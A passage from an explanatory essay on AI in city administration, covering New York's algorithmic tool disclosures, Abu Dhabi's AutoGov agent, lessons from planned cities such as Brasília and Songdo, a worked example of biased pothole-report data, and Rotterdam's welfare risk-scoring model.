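# Legitimacy, lock-in and failure when AI systems administer cities

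## What it means for AI to administer a city

AI administration is the use of artificial intelligence to advise on, make or carry out decisions that a city government is responsible for. A city makes a great many of these decisions, and most are small. On an ordinary day it approves the drawings for a house extension, sends an inspector to a restaurant, works out whether a family qualifies for help with its rent, retimes the traffic lights, tests the drinking water, sends police to a burglary and fines the owner of a loud car. These responsibilities vary by city. New York City runs its own schools and child-protection service, while many smaller American cities leave both to other bodies.

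Nearly all of this work follows the same steps. A resident asks for something, or an official notices something. Staff collect the facts, compare them with a rule or a budget, reach a decision and act on it. The way residents make requests has changed a good deal. In 1970, according to Chu and Rouault's *Between Hype and Reality* (2026), someone reporting a pothole went to a municipal office, spoke to a worker and filed paperwork. Cities have since replaced the counters with websites and the one-off phone calls with 311 systems, the American non-emergency lines for city services.

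AI can be used at any of these steps. New York is the best place to see where it is used, because a law there requires agencies to disclose their tools every year. The latest disclosure, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers most of what a city does. The 311 app takes a resident's photo of a problem and suggests which kind of complaint to file. Roadside cameras record loud vehicles, and software distinguishes mufflers from horns and tries to read the licence plate; staff check the recording before anyone issues a summons. Police compare images from investigations with arrest and parole photos. The water department gets flood alerts from road cameras. In midtown Manhattan, software has chosen traffic signal timings based on measured travel times since 2011.

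### Three levels of delegation

Those examples differ in how much the city delegates. Suppose a homeowner applies for a permit to build an extension. At the lowest level of delegation, the system only advises. It reads the drawings, writes a summary and points out that a fire exit seems to be missing, and then an examiner decides. At the middle level, the system reaches a decision, such as "approve with conditions", and an official reviews it. At the highest level, the system checks the drawings and issues the permit without anyone at the city looking at the file.

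The New York office asks agencies to label each tool's autonomy, and it divides the middle level in two. A "supervised" tool needs an employee's explicit permission before it acts, while a "monitored" tool acts unless an employee overrides it. If the employee is too busy to respond, only the monitored tool's decision takes effect.

| Delegation level | The building permit | New York's label | Entries for 2025 | A real tool with that label |
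|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an official | System summarises, examiner decides | Informative | 40 | Fire-risk scores for buildings |
| Decides subject to review | System recommends, examiner approves or overrides | Supervised or monitored | 23 and 11 | Muffler-noise detection (supervised) |
| Decides and acts alone | System issues the permit | Fully autonomous | 12 | Translation of the city website |

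None of the 12 fully autonomous tools grants or refuses a permit or a benefit. They caption meetings, translate web pages, answer questions, spot flooding and show pupils their chances of getting into a particular high school. One of them, the MyCity chatbot, is no longer available. The office's guidance gives a made-up example of a chatbot that receives permit documents and issues a decision without staff review, but the Department of Buildings reported no algorithmic tools for 2025.

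The level depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. The guidance illustrates all four labels with the same invented score, which rates a resident's need for supportive services. Depending on the label, a case manager can ignore the score, can choose whether to make it final, must document a reason for rejecting it, or doesn't see it before the program enrols the resident.

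Agencies assign the labels, and they do not all interpret them the same way. Machine translation of the website counts as fully autonomous. Machine translation of text messages between residents and 311 counts as informative, although an operator who cannot read the resident's language cannot check the outgoing reply. Homebase, a program that helps households stay out of homeless shelters, reports its scoring questionnaire as monitored. Workers there can override only a limited number of results, and only with a supervisor's permission, so despite the nominal review the questionnaire may in practice be quite close to fully autonomous.

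### From scoring models to agents

The Homebase questionnaire, which dates from 2012, is a good example of what cities meant by an algorithm in the 2010s. An applicant answers questions about housing, work, family and past stays in shelters. Each answer is worth points, and applicants who score above a threshold can get fuller help, such as financial assistance and case management. Researchers chose the predictive factors by looking at which earlier enrollees had ended up in a shelter.

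New York's child-protection agency has used a more elaborate model of the same family since 2018. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality-assurance unit has time to review about 3,000. The model estimates how likely each child is to suffer substantiated physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months and ranks the open investigations. The unit then reviews the ones at the top. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The Fire Department's model, in use since 2019, scores buildings from one to nine by combining the chance of a fire with the likely harm to people. The department uses these scores to schedule inspections across roughly 330,000 buildings.

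A scoring model of this kind takes in a record and outputs a number or a place in a queue. People do everything after that. This makes the model fairly easy to test. The child-protection agency, for example, trained its model on about 815,000 past observations and tested it on another 205,000 whose outcomes it already knew.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as filing a renewal, instead of only answering a question. The clearest municipal example is in Abu Dhabi, the emirate that contains the capital of the United Arab Emirates. Its government delivers services through a single app, TAMM, whose AutoGov function carries out routine tasks for residents who switch it on. According to *TAMM & AI in Government*, an interview by Yovchev (2026) with the emirate's digital chief, Wesam Lootah, AutoGov detects when a licence is about to expire, checks whether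 the holder is still eligible and coordinates with the government bodies concerned. It then does the paperwork and pays what the resident owes, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*.

With the renewal, unlike the score, the agent starts the process itself. It also needs permission to read and change other offices' records, and usually to move money. Each step builds on the one before, so a wrong expiry date at the start can lead to a payment nobody owed. Testing is also harder because there is no single number to compare with a known outcome. Santi Garces, Boston's chief information officer, prefers narrow agents because he finds them easier to evaluate, and he would rather chain together small parts that he knows are reliable.

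Garces was speaking on a Harvard podcast, Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, where Mitch Weiss of Harvard Business School argued against drawing a hard line between agents and everything else. Weiss would instead ask how agentic a system is, meaning how much capacity it has to execute tasks, learn, remember, collaborate and sense what is going on around it. This seems right, and it also separates a system's capacity from the authority delegated to it. Garces can ask his own toolkit how Boston might deal better with snow, and it will search the city's open data, compare response times by neighbourhood and year, and suggest improvements. However many steps it takes, the toolkit is only giving advice, so a system can be highly agentic at the lowest level of delegation. Even a crude points table has more authority than that if its scores decide who gets help.

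Even in Boston, an active city in its use of AI, Garces said his toolkit could not yet fully do a task for him. The city had just launched an AI search tool for its website. The share of users reporting a good experience rose from 10 percent with the old search to 34 percent with the new one, a figure Garces called "still not great".

### What New York counts

Under New York City's disclosure law, Local Law 35 of 2022, agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. The number of agencies reporting tools over those years was 11, 14, 13 and 19. Another 39 agencies took part in 2025 but reported none. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) calls New York one of a few cities to publish exactly which algorithms its agencies use, so these figures strongly influence discussions of municipal AI, but they need to be interpreted with some care.

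A tool must meet three conditions to get on the list. It must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis, an agency must use it to make or help make decisions, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. The guidance gives examples of tools that do not count. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down is excluded because the office sees no material effect on the public. A dashboard that leads managers to move staff between neighbourhoods is excluded because displaying performance figures is not data analysis in the law's sense. An automated application form for a benefit is also excluded when state law has already fixed the criteria.

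The last exclusion is the most serious, because a resident turned away by an online form is no better off if the form applied a hand-written rule instead of a trained model. In the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), the city tells its council much the same in general terms, saying that some tools on the list are not AI and that the list need not include every use of AI by the city.

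The list also includes software that nobody would describe as running a city. The health department has 17 entries, the most of any agency, and 13 of them are laboratory programs for analysing genetic sequences from viruses and bacteria. These programs matter for tracking outbreaks. The environmental department has an entry for using Google's Gemini once to help make an app icon. Each entry counts equally, so the icon has the same weight as facial recognition or gunshot detection, which are among the police department's three entries.

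The total grew partly because agencies reported tools they were already using. It rose by 31, but only 28 of the 86 tools came into use in 2025, so at least three older tools must have joined the list that year. The comptroller's office, which reported for the first time, had been using Google Translate since 2014. Reports before 2023 also gave the number of tools that agencies had identified, so readers could see how selective agencies were. When a council member asked why that figure had disappeared, the official Alex Foard attributed it to the move from an earlier executive order to the present arrangements (citymeetings.nyc, *QA on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, 2024).

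The list also lags behind current use. It still gives "daily" as the frequency of use for a program that scans restaurant reviews for signs of food poisoning, though the health department has received no data for it since January 31, 2025. In July 2026, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* described AI tools that help check residents' videos of idling vehicles, and a growing pilot of street sensors that analyse traffic. Neither has an entry for 2025, perhaps because they started too late or did not meet the definition at the time.

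So the count of 86 is a poor measure of how far AI administers New York. The entries do show that in 2025 the city used AI widely to draft, translate, rank and detect, and that it reported no tool that decided on a resident's permit or benefit without an employee able to step in.

### What Abu Dhabi runs and what it plans

Abu Dhabi's plan is much more ambitious. Rashid (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* that the emirate has budgeted 13 billion dirhams to transform its digital services by 2027. By then, the government intends to be the world's first "fully AI-native government" (Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, 2025), with AI completely integrated across public entities. An emirate is more than a city, and its government does work that a state or ministry would do elsewhere, but it also handles ordinary city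 work such as vehicle registrations, parking fines and broken streetlights.

Abu Dhabi already uses AI for a fair amount of its administration. AutoGov has been available since October 2025, and at its launch the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement listed its tasks as licence renewals, utility payments and routine health appointments. Lootah told Yovchev that more than 100 uses of AI were live in over 40 government entities by October 2026. Software checks footage from more than 625 road cameras for hazards. More than 10,000 physicians use AI to retrieve patient information but make the clinical judgements themselves. TAMM offers more than 1,170 services, some of them from private companies, and handles over 17 million transactions a year.

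Lootah also said that 96 percent of those transactions were "completed autonomously". For decades, ordinary online payments have also gone through without an official handling them, so the figure does not measure the share of government work that AI does.

Abu Dhabi plans more uses of AI than it has in operation. In September 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement announced that AI was reaching "operational scale" across all government departments. A year later Lootah still had more than 200 uses in development, twice as many as were live. *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* (Rasheed, 2026) reports on a display at a technology fair, which doesn't show that the projects are in service. In October 2026 the emirate also launched TAMM Global, a private company that will offer the platform to governments worldwide, according to TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi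 launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026). This worldwide offering counts as a plan until another government runs its services on the platform.

Abu Dhabi has handed over the most work to AI in areas where the answer is nearly always yes. Someone whose circumstances have not changed will normally get a renewal, so automation changes only who fills in the form. The tasks AutoGov took on at its launch do not include refusing permits or cutting off benefits. Other cities may also struggle to match Abu Dhabi's speed. Stanciuc argues that the model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. Rashid's more practical explanation is that the government has the money and authority to make other bodies take part. For example, a licensed clinic that stays out of the emirate's health-record exchange without an exemption can fail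 to get its licence renewed.

### Why a city is not a company

Companies also use scoring models and agents, often the same products that cities use, but a customer whose bank installs a bad chatbot can change banks. A homeowner who needs a permit has to apply to the one building department with authority over her street, and she can get away from it only by selling the house. A city's decisions also have the force of law, so someone who ignores a fine can end up in court, and a restaurant that fails its inspection may have to close.

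Most residents cannot leave when an automated city service fails, so it matters how such systems go wrong and how soon anyone notices. There is also the question of what makes a system's decision legitimate when it binds a resident who never agreed to have the system decide. The city itself can become locked in to a supplier. Once its permits, payments and records all run through one company's platform, switching may cost more than putting up with bad service.

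## What planned cities show about design from above

AI administration is too new to have a long record, but governments have handed whole cities to experts before, and some of those cities are now old enough to judge. Twentieth-century planners used general principles to decide where people should live, work and shop, and the people who later moved in had little say. The best-known account of why such schemes go wrong is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott. Critics of the "smart city", a city run with sensors and data, have since applied his account to software.

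### Scott's four conditions

Scott sought to explain some of the worst things governments did in the twentieth century, including Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages. He argues that a disaster on that scale needs four conditions at once: administrative simplification, an ideology he calls high modernism, a state able and willing to impose its plans, and a society unable to resist them.

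A government has to simplify a society before it can reorganise it. Land registers, permanent surnames and standard weights make a society more legible, meaning that its people and places better fit standard categories that an administration can record, compare and act on. These records also change what they describe. Once a land register has the force of law, the person it lists as owner is the owner, whatever arrangement the village had before. Scott regards all this as ordinary government. The same population records can help officials pay poor relief or round up a minority. Simplification therefore makes a state capable of a grand scheme without giving it a reason to attempt one.

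Scott traces the design of cities from above to high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from general principles. He separates it from science because its believers borrowed the prestige of science without its habit of doubt. They also tended to trust their eyes, and assumed that a city that looked regular from the air was efficient. His main example is the Swiss-French architect Le Corbusier, who thought that a city's design had one correct answer, which an expert could calculate. On that view there was nothing to vote on, and Le Corbusier boasted that his plan took no account of existing regulations or "the cries of the electorate". Scott does not consider high modernism dangerous by itself, because he thinks planners' ambitions could lead to useful reform where they had to negotiate with organised citizens, as in parliamentary democracies.

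The ambition becomes a threat when a state is willing to use force to carry it out. Le Corbusier spent much of his career looking for a ruler who would give him a free hand, and he mostly failed to find one. Even Stalin's officials thought his plan for Moscow too radical. The state must also meet little opposition, which is why Scott finds the worst cases after wars, revolutions and economic collapse, or under colonial rule. Scott calls state force and weak opposition closely linked, and they are hard to separate because how much a state can impose depends on how much resistance it meets.

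The four conditions explain why nobody stops a bad plan. Scott has a separate argument for why the plan is bad in the first place, which he illustrates with the work-to-rule strike. Workers in such a strike do only what the rulebook requires, and production nearly stops because every workplace relies on unwritten habits and improvisations. A planned city or farm depends on the same kind of practical knowledge, which Scott calls mētis. If the planners leave no room for it, the plan fails the people it was meant for.

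The failure can take a long time to show. In *The Smart Enough City*, Ben Green retells Scott's story of German foresters who, around 1800, replaced mixed woodland with rows of uniform trees. Timber production soared, and other countries copied the method. After one or two generations of trees, roughly a century, production fell severely and some forests died. The foresters had cleared the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil rich and the trees resistant to disease.

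### Brasília

Brasília is the closest anyone has come to building a high-modernist city. Juscelino Kubitschek, Brazil's president from 1956 to 1961, made a new capital his first priority. Lúcio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with very rough sketches, Oscar Niemeyer designed the public buildings, and construction began almost immediately on an empty plateau nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. A state agency controlled the land, the contracts and the commercial licences, so the planners had no property owners to bargain with. Scott's account of what happened next relies on *The Modernist City* (1989), anthropologist James Holston's ethnography of Brasília.

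Brasília's planners assumed they could calculate what residents needed. They put housing, work, recreation and government in separate zones and grouped the apartment blocks into units called superquadras. Each had about 360 apartments for 1,500 to 2,500 people, with its own nursery and elementary school. Every four superquadras shared a secondary school, a cinema, a social club, sports facilities and shops. Each resident had 25 square metres of green space, UNESCO's ideal figure. Much of the plan was generous. Costa and Niemeyer wanted to get rid of slums and pollution, and gave officials of different ranks similar housing.

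Brasília's planners left out the street as a public place. In Rio or São Paulo, people went to the square or a busy corner to shop, play cards, run into friends and occasionally riot. Brasília had roads for cars and a ceremonial plaza so large that Scott compares meeting a friend there to meeting one in the Gobi desert. Residents complained that the city had no street corners, and they coined the word *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis", for what living there did to them. When Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in superquadras, to draw a picture of home, none drew an apartment building. The city was also hard to navigate because its districts looked alike and had abbreviations for names. These names made sense to an administrator with the whole plan in view but were little help to a pedestrian.

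The planners also failed to provide for the people who built the city. More than 60,000 workers came to construct Brasília, and the government expected them to leave when they had finished. They soon outgrew their temporary housing, occupied nearby land and built their own houses. Then they organised to demand services and secure title to the land, and largely got both. By 1980, 75 percent of Brasília's population lived in settlements that the planners had never anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people projected for it. Some rich residents also moved out, to private houses and clubs on the edge of the city.

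Scott concludes that the planned and unplanned parts of Brasília depended on each other, and that such an orderly centre could hardly exist without a disorderly margin to support it. Chandigarh, the Indian state capital whose design Le Corbusier took over from other architects, is some evidence for this, because an unplanned city also grew up around its austere centre. The evidence on who lived where in Brasília is thinner. The geographer Alan Gilbert, reviewing Holston's book, thought its sections on residential segregation needed more hard data, though he did not think this undermined the work.

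By Scott's account, however, Brasília did not meet all four of his conditions. The squatters won because Brazil had reasonably competitive elections and politicians wanted their votes. The planners had a simplified scheme and confidence in it, but they faced people who could fight back, so the result was a dull and divided capital rather than a catastrophe. Brasília is a better guide to AI administration than the Soviet farms because residents of New York or Boston can also organise, sue and vote. An overconfident system there is likely to produce a service that works badly for many people and is hard for them to change.

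### Jane Jacobs and the order of the street

Scott's account of Brasília leaves open what makes a city work, and for that he draws on Jane Jacobs, a writer and campaigner whose *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) attacked the planning doctrines of her day. Jacobs started from street level rather than from the view out of an aeroplane, as Le Corbusier had.

Jacobs thought that streets are safe mainly because ordinary people keep an eye on them while doing something else, and that police can do little on a street where nobody else is watching. One day, from her second-floor window in Manhattan, she saw a man trying to coax a girl of eight or nine to go with him. Before she could decide whether to intervene, the butcher's wife, the delicatessen owner, a fruit seller, a laundryman and two customers from a bar had come out. Nobody called the police or needed to. The delicatessen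 owner also kept neighbours' keys in a drawer for late-arriving visitors to collect. No public agency could easily provide that service, because it depends on people knowing each other slightly without being friends.

Jacobs tried to name the causes of street order. She argued that a district needs a mixture of uses, so that people are about at different hours. A restaurant in a street of offices has to make its money between mid-morning and mid-afternoon, whereas one on a mixed street has customers into the evening, and they help keep the street safe. Blocks should be short, so that people take many different routes. Buildings should vary in age and condition, because shabby ones have cheap rents and let in businesses that could not afford new premises. Jacobs called the result a highly developed form of order, though a planner looking at it on a map would see a mess. *The Smart Enough City*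 explains that she saw a city as a problem of "organized complexity", with too many connected parts for the equations planners were using.

Planners blamed disorder in old neighbourhoods on the jumble of uses and proposed to separate them. Jacobs thought the jumble kept order, so separating the uses would destroy it. Brasília is close to a test of the two views, and its residents' complaints are much what Jacobs would have predicted. However, her own evidence is limited to careful observation of a few districts, such as Boston's North End, that she chose partly because they were thriving. She also left a role for planners, since someone has to lay out the streets to create the short blocks she recommended.

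### Songdo, a city with sensors

Songdo applied new technology to the old ambition of designing a city from above. South Korea announced it in 2002 as an international business city on land reclaimed from a tidal flat, 50 kilometres from Seoul. The American developer Gale International and a subsidiary of the Korean steelmaker POSCO broke ground in 2005, and the total cost will probably exceed $40 billion. *Songdo City* (Jung, 2024), written for the Charter Cities Institute, traces the results. The institute promotes new cities, so it has no obvious reason to play down their successes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has published a more favourable case study, *Autonomous urban systems in Songdo, Republic of Korea*.

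| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| 500,000 residents by 2020 | Approaching 200,000 in late 2024 (Jung) |
| $6 billion of foreign investment | A reported $16 billion by 2023, for a wider economic zone that includes Songdo (Jung) |
| A home for international business and its staff | 3 percent of residents foreign-born in 2020 (Jung) |
| A quarter of the carbon emissions of a comparable city | Emissions per person about 40 percent lower (ITU) |
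| Household waste sent by tube to a central plant | The tubes work, but people leave rubbish beside the bins (Jung) |

The shortage of residents, the most quoted of these results, has little to do with technology. Jung attributes Songdo's slow growth to the 2008 recession, tax breaks that excluded Korean companies, and later presidents who preferred to spend money further from Seoul. Many of the people who moved there were Koreans who commute to jobs in the capital. By late 2024 Songdo had not fully lost its reputation as a ghost city, but it was about 90 percent developed, its population was still rising, and biotechnology, led by Korean firms, had become one of its main industries.

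The waste system is a better test of Scott's argument. Residents sort rubbish into approved bags and open the chute with an identity card. Sensors reject badly sorted bags, and repeat offenders can be fined. But the designers did not account for people who leave their bags beside the chute, which Jung presumes they do because it is too far away or too much trouble to use. The failure is small, but it shows that a system can enforce its rules on everyone who uses it and still be unable to control people who don't.

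The two sources are hard to reconcile on energy. ITU reports that buildings in Songdo use 30 to 40 percent less energy, but a study cited by Jung found that the average resident used more electricity and water than the average South Korean. Both could be true if efficient buildings house people who consume a lot, and the sensors, screens and waste tubes also need power. But even a 40 percent cut in emissions is well short of the original aim, which amounted to a 75 percent cut.

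Songdo's services also gave its operators considerable power over daily life. Cameras and microphones alert the police to "abnormal actions and sounds". Cisco, the American networking company, built the city's digital infrastructure and was also given the job of running services on it. Appointed officials handle much of the day-to-day government. Jung finds that residents generally appreciate the amenities but notes that researchers have seldom studied what living there is like.

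Like Brasília, Songdo has a poorer neighbour, the low-income settlement of Hambak Village on its edge. More foreign immigrants have settled there than in Songdo because they could not afford to live in the new city. Hambak also has problems with waste and pollution. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Smart Cities and the K-AI City Planning Challenge*, uses Songdo and two other Korean projects to argue that the hardest urban problems begin outside a project's boundary. A dashboard that covers only the planned district will not show these problems.

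Promoters still design for imagined residents. *Platform City People* (Murakami Wood, 2025) examines the publicity and founding documents of five later schemes, including NEOM in Saudi Arabia and an abandoned project in Toronto. These documents describe residents as entrepreneurs who are comfortable with technology and happy to be watched for their own good. Le Corbusier similarly planned for a standard human being who needed fixed amounts of air, light and floor space. Marketing material is poor evidence of how anyone will live in these places, but it shows whose needs the developers had in mind.

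### Plans that worked

Scott chose his cases because they failed. In a 1999 review, the political scientist David Laitin complained that the evidence was selective and that Scott made only minimal attempts to weigh evidence against his argument. Studying only failures can show what they have in common, but many successful schemes may have had the same features. Jung counts Singapore and Shenzhen among the new cities that succeeded, and both had powerful governments.

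Scott drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, which he calls the United States' own high-modernist experiment, but cut it because the book was too long. It might have helped show what happens when ambitious planners work in a democracy. Others accept that the schemes failed but dispute the reason. Russell Hardin, another political scientist, thought collective farms failed because farmers had no incentive to work hard on them, not because planners were ignorant of local conditions.

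Brasília has done better than its early residents might have expected. Brazil's Federal District, which contains the city, has the highest income per head in the country, and UNESCO made the planned centre a World Heritage site in 1987. Government salaries probably explain most of the income, and a capital would have those whatever its layout. Still, a great many people wanted to live and work there, which anyone who judged the city only by *brasilite* would have missed.

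The best evidence in favour of planning comes from Tanzania, where Scott found one of his disasters. In the 1970s the government was forcing farmers into planned villages, but it also began using World Bank money to mark out plots on empty land at the edges of seven cities. It provided water mains and mostly unpaved roads, then charged people a fee for a plot where they could build their own house. Planners call this approach "sites and services". *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods* (Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2020) examined 12 such neighbourhoods more than three decades later.

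They compared land on either side of each project boundary, using only areas within 500 metres of it that had been empty when the projects began. Satellite images and building surveys showed what people had since built there. Land so close together should be similar in most respects, so a sudden difference at the boundary is probably due to the project.

In the three cities with detailed surveys, buildings on the planned side covered about 50 percent more ground and were 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, which the project had not supplied. Judging by their features, the houses were worth about 56 percent more. In Dar es Salaam, the largest city, Michaels and colleagues estimated that land gained at least $75 to $100 in value per square metre of plot, at a cost of at most $13. Satellite images of all seven cities showed that buildings on the planned side were about 12 percent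 larger, a smaller difference than in the surveys, and more regularly laid out. Neither the surveys nor the images showed better roofs on the planned side.

Some of the advantage came from the residents rather than the plan. When Michaels and colleagues compared houses belonging to the same owner inside and outside the projects, the difference in quality shrank by about a third. The planned areas attracted better-educated residents and the scheme had not been open to the poorest, although 45 percent of adults in those areas had no more than a primary education. The researchers also cannot rule out that some of the value would otherwise have appeared elsewhere in the same cities.

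The government also tried to improve 12 existing slums. It spent similar amounts on roads and water but did not lay out formal plots. Decades later, housing there was no better than in nearby areas, and by some measures worse. The new roads and pipes had apparently decayed. This comparison is weaker, because no one knows what the slums would have become without the money. Still, the result is a warning to cities buying AI systems, because they nearly always have to fit those systems into existing departments with their own habits and records.

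Grids have a good record elsewhere too. Michaels and colleagues cite Gary Libecap and Dean Lueck, who found lasting gains in American land values where surveyors had laid out regular plots instead of irregular ones. New York's commissioners drew most of Manhattan's grid in 1811, when much of the land was still countryside, and owners have decided what to build there ever since.

The successful schemes let residents decide most things later. A plot in Dar es Salaam could hold a house, a shop or both, and its owner could add a room when she had the money, whereas a superquadra apartment in Brasília did not even have a balcony to decorate. A rule that governments should plan streets and plots and leave daily life alone fits only some of the evidence. It fits the Tanzanian comparison very well, since one government succeeded when it marked out plots and did great harm when it told people how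 to live. It fits Brasília less well, because the streets its planners drew did as much as anything to empty the city of pedestrians, and few people complained about having the schools and clinics they planned in detail.

City software contains both kinds of planning. A shared address register or a common format for permit files is like a grid, because many offices can use it for purposes its designers never thought of. A system that decides what help a family needs is more like a superquadra, and whether anyone can alter the result matters much more.

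### The analogy to AI administration

In *The Smart Enough City*, Green argues that smart-city enthusiasts have repeated the high modernists' mistake with different instruments. The planners wanted a city that looked orderly from the air, and their successors want one that looks orderly in the data. Put as an argument about AI administration, the analogy runs as follows:

1. An administration acts on its records, and those records leave out much of what residents and front-line staff know.
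2. Public services depend on some of the knowledge that is left out.
3. People usually make up for the gap, by using their judgement, bending a rule or campaigning to have it changed.
4. An AI system also acts on records, and the more a city delegates to it, the fewer people are in a position to make up for the gap.
5. So a city that delegates a great deal, trusts the system over people's objections and gives them no effective way to object should expect failures that its own records do not show.

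The first premise is hard to dispute, and Brasília and Jacobs's street both support the second. The third is true, but an official who can bend a rule for a deserving applicant can also bend it for a friend. Scott accepts that local practice often goes together with domination and exclusion. The fourth premise matters most, but no planned city can establish it, since Brasília's officials had no software to delegate to. Evidence for it has to come from automated services.

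One of the analogy's two main weaknesses is that software is easier to change than buildings. Nobody could move Brasília's apartment blocks once they were up, whereas a city can change a threshold in a scoring model in an afternoon. A bad rule in software need not last for decades, provided somebody notices the fault and has the authority to correct it. In one respect, though, the physical city was easier to change. Brasília's builders put up houses without permission where the plan had none, but a resident whose circumstances do not fit a benefits model cannot add a category to it and has to wait for the city or its supplier to do so.

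The other weakness is that markets and companies simplify too. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book at the end of a long campaign by Austrian-school economists against central planning. Scott denies that his argument favours free markets, because he thinks large companies standardise the world as thoroughly as states do, except that companies must profit from it. Songdo supports his view, since private firms did much of the planning there, and it suggests that a city cannot avoid the problem by buying its system from a company. But if every large organisation simplifies, simplification alone cannot explain the disasters. The paper form that an AI system replaces also reduced a family's troubles to a few boxes. Supermarkets treat millions of shoppers as averages without doing them serious harm, partly because shoppers can go elsewhere more easily than a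 city's residents can.

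## Legibility: what an automated system needs a city to look like

Before an AI system can run a service, somebody has to make the people and places involved legible by sorting them into standard categories. A caseworker who remembers that a family is close to breaking point knows something useful, but nobody else can search for it. If she enters "rent arrears: two months" on a standard form, a colleague in another office can find every family with the same entry and send each of them money.

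Surveillance means watching people, which doesn't necessarily make them more legible. The shopkeepers on Jane Jacobs's street watched it all day and kept no records. Surveillance and legibility overlap when software turns camera footage into a record, as New York's does when it matches a loud exhaust to a licence plate. A city can also gain legibility without watching anyone, since residents fill in many of its forms themselves.

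Legibility lets the state see the public, and transparency works in the other direction. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the related word "scrutability" for how well outsiders can understand a government's decisions and tell who is responsible for them, and calls it something like the inverse of Scott's legibility. A city can have much more legibility than transparency, or the reverse. Rotterdam, for example, held hundreds of facts about each of its welfare recipients, but they had no good way to find out how the city was using that information.

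### From a pothole to a score

Suppose a city wants safe roads. It first chooses categories, for example by deciding how deep a hole must be to count as a pothole. Next it records the potholes, but misses any that nobody reports. Safety is hard to measure, so the city picks a stand-in that it can count, such as the number of reports. It then sends crews wherever that number is highest.

After that, people adapt. Residents who see a crew arrive soon after they complain will complain again, and those who wait in vain will stop. If managers judge crews by the number of reports they close, the crews have a reason to fill three shallow potholes before one deep one.

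Problems often arise from the choice of proxy. The number of pothole reports depends both on how many potholes there are and on whether residents have the time and confidence to complain, so a system cannot tell from the count alone whether a neighbourhood has more potholes or more residents who report them.

### Two districts with equally bad roads

Districts A and B each have 500 road defects. Residents of A report 80 percent of theirs and residents of B report 20 percent, so the city receives 400 reports from A and 100 from B. If the city allocates crews in proportion to reports, A gets four-fifths of them. This example assumes that the crews can mend 250 defects a year and mend only reported ones, and that no new defects or reports appear.

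| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Reports | 400 | 100 |
| Repairs in year one | 200 | 50 |
| Repairs in year two | 200 | 50 |
| Defects left | 100 | 400 |
| Reports left | 0 | 0 |

After two years the crews have dealt with every report, so the backlog is zero. Yet 500 defects remain, 400 of them in B, and a manager looking at the backlog would have no reason to worry.

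Now the city uses its repair record to train a model that predicts where roads will need work, so that crews can go out before anyone complains. Of the 500 repairs on record, 400 were in district A. The model therefore predicts that four-fifths of the defects are in A, and the city sends four-fifths of its crews there, although A has only one-fifth of the remaining defects. A test against the next year's repairs could easily miss the mistake, because most of those repairs will again be in A, where most of the crews went.

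The severity of this problem depends on how the city allocates crews. Dividing them in proportion to reports keeps A's share at 80 percent. If the city had instead sent every crew to the district with the most reports, the first year's record would show 250 repairs in A and none in B, and a model would be trained on a record with no sign of damage to B's roads. Adaptation makes the problem worse under either rule. If B's residents had become discouraged and reported only 10 percent of the original defects, A's share of the reports would have been 89 percent.

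An independent street survey would break the loop, because its results do not depend on who complains. The city could inspect a random tenth of the streets in each district. At the start it would have found about 50 defects in each, with some variation due to chance, and concluded that the roads were equally bad. It could also have worked out the two reporting rates by comparing the survey with the reports. It could then have counted each report from A as 1.25 defects and each report from B as five, and divided the crews equally.

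That correction gives the number of defects in B but not their locations, so somebody would still have to find the 400 that nobody reported. The survey also uses the city's own categories. If those categories treat a pothole outside a clinic the same as one outside a warehouse, crews can't use even a perfect count to decide which to mend first.

### What Rotterdam's welfare model took in

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and regularly checks whether some of them still qualify. In 2017 it began using a machine-learning model to help choose whom to check. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. The city wanted to find benefits that no longer matched people's circumstances. As a proxy, the model measured how closely a person resembled those whom earlier checks had caught.

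According to *Methodology*, published by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later analysed the system, the model used 315 inputs about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, children, past relationships and command of Dutch. It combined 500 decision trees. Each tree checked up to nine conditions, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a value based on the results. Each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined values gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and selected, on average, about the top 1,000 for investigation each year.

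*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, 2023) reports that 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' own assessments. For one field, the system converted any comment to a 1 and a blank to a 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes, so they had no chance to adapt to it. Another input coded each person's language as a number. Half the people were coded 0, and the city did not know what that meant.

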